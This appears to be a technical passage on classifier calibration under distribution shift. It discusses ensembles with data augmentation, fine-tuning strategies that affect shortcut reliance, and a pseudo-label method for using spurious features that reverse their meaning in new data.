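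Methods that lower confidence can also lower it too much when combined. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* reports that ensembles and data augmentation each improve calibration alone but can make it worse together. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers confidence wherever they disagree. Augmentation that softens the labels lowers it further. If a network has a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%, either technique might bring both figures to about 82%, while the two together might give an accuracy of 83% and a confidence of 77%. The paper attributes the worse calibration to this compounding underconfidence and proposes a correction that keeps the gain in accuracy. If augmentation helped calibration only by removing a cause of overconfident errors, averaging several augmented networks should be less likely to produce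 underconfidence.

### How much of the encoder to retrain

The choice between training only the head and fine-tuning the whole network also affects shortcuts and calibration. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared these two options with a third, which trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network. Earlier work had proposed this order because fine-tuning can distort useful pretrained features.

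To measure reliance on a shortcut, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but the digit nearly always matched it in training. The table gives the accuracy on pictures from another dataset, with the digits paired at random:

| Adaptation | Digit matches 95% (%) | Digit matches 99% (%) | Digit matches 100% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
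| Whole network | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Head, then whole network | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Whole network, no pretraining | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning the whole network at once made it rely heavily on the digit. When only the head was trained, the pretrained features largely prevented this reliance. If shortcuts were the main cause of overconfidence, fine-tuned networks should also be the worst calibrated on other tasks.

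Higher accuracy came with better calibration in only some cases. When networks trained on sketches classified other styles of image, direct fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy, 45.2%, and by far the highest calibration error, 0.36. On new subtypes of 17 groups of animals, direct fine-tuning was again less accurate than training the head first, at 71.7% compared with 82.6%, but its calibration error was lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.13. Neither task included a measured shortcut, so these results don't refute the causal claim.

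Trivedi and colleagues then changed how they trained the head. In one version, they shifted each image's features slightly in the direction that made the prediction most uncertain, then trained the head on the shifted features. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, this reduced the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.089, while accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.5%. The calibration error on ordinary pictures also fell, from 0.041 to 0.031.

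Here calibration improved by far more than the change in accuracy explains. Starting from heads like this one also made fine-tuned networks rely less on the digits, raising accuracy under random pairing by at least 2 points. But the two effects appeared on different datasets, and showing how much of the calibration improvement came from smaller logits would require fitting a temperature to each head. On the animal images, the same change left the calibration error under corruption at 0.131.

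### Keeping the spurious feature

All these repairs try to make a classifier ignore the spurious feature, but ignoring it discards information. If most cows in the new pictures also stand on grass, grass is good evidence for "cow". A classifier that uses only the animal can still be calibrated on average, but it will be underconfident about unclear cows on grass and overconfident about unclear cows on sand. The rival view is that a classifier should keep the feature and weight it correctly.

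Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated Ensembles Can Mitigate Accuracy Tradeoffs under Distribution Shift*, average the predictions of an ordinary classifier and one trained to be robust. They first calibrate both on images like those used in training, because an overconfident model would otherwise dominate the average. The average is meant to follow the ordinary model when that model's confidence is high and the robust one when it is low. With only two classes, if the ordinary model gives "camel" 0.55 and the robust one gives "cow" 0.70, the average favors "cow" at 0.575.

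Their analysis of simplified cases adds the condition that the spurious feature must not reverse its meaning in the new data. For the cow on the beach, if the ordinary model answers "camel" at 0.89, averaging the two models' probabilities gives "cow" only about 0.41, so the combined answer is "camel" even if the models are calibrated on familiar images.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes a method that can cope with a reversal, by using unlabeled images from the new setting. It starts with a calibrated classifier that uses only core features and lets it assign provisional labels to the new images. A second classifier learns to predict these labels from the spurious feature. Because the provisional labels contain errors, the method corrects the second classifier's output. If $q$ is the share of images with a given spurious feature that receive the provisional label 1, and $\epsilon_0$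 and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of true 0s and 1s that receive the right label, the true probability of label 1 is

$$P(y{=}1 \mid s) = \frac{q + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

In the synthetic experiment described earlier, the core feature matched the true label in 75% of test cases, and the spurious feature did so in only 10%. The method draws provisional labels at random from the core classifier's probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, so they are correct 62.5% of the time. Among cases whose spurious feature indicates label 1, 40% receive 1 as their provisional label. The formula then gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the spurious feature's actual accuracy, without using any labeled test cases.

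The last step combines the evidence from the two features using the log-odds formula given earlier. In this example, the combined classifier follows the reversed spurious feature and should be right 90% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.90. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 75% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.75. The measured accuracies were 89.2% with this adaptation and 74.7% without it.

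The theorem behind the method requires that the core features predict the label at least slightly in the new setting, and with the same probabilities as before. Core and spurious features must also be independent given the label, which would not hold if, for example, cows on beaches were usually farther from the camera. In a second synthetic experiment that violated this independence condition, the method still reached 88.6%. The gains were smaller on real images. For sketches in PACS, accuracy rose from 65.4% with ordinary training to 71.8%, but 4.3 percentage points of that gain came before any adaptation. On the tissue samples of Camelyon17, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

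The core classifier also has to be calibrated. Suppose that in the synthetic example it reported 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The method would then estimate the accuracy of the provisional labels as 82% and the probability for the spurious feature as 0.25 instead of 0.10. Because the combined classifier would give too much weight to the core feature and too little to the spurious one, it would follow the core feature whenever the two conflicted. Its accuracy would fall back to 75%, but its mean confidence would stay at 0.90. The paper's method therefore includes a calibration step, such as temperature scaling, before adaptation, and this step improved its results on Colored MNIST.
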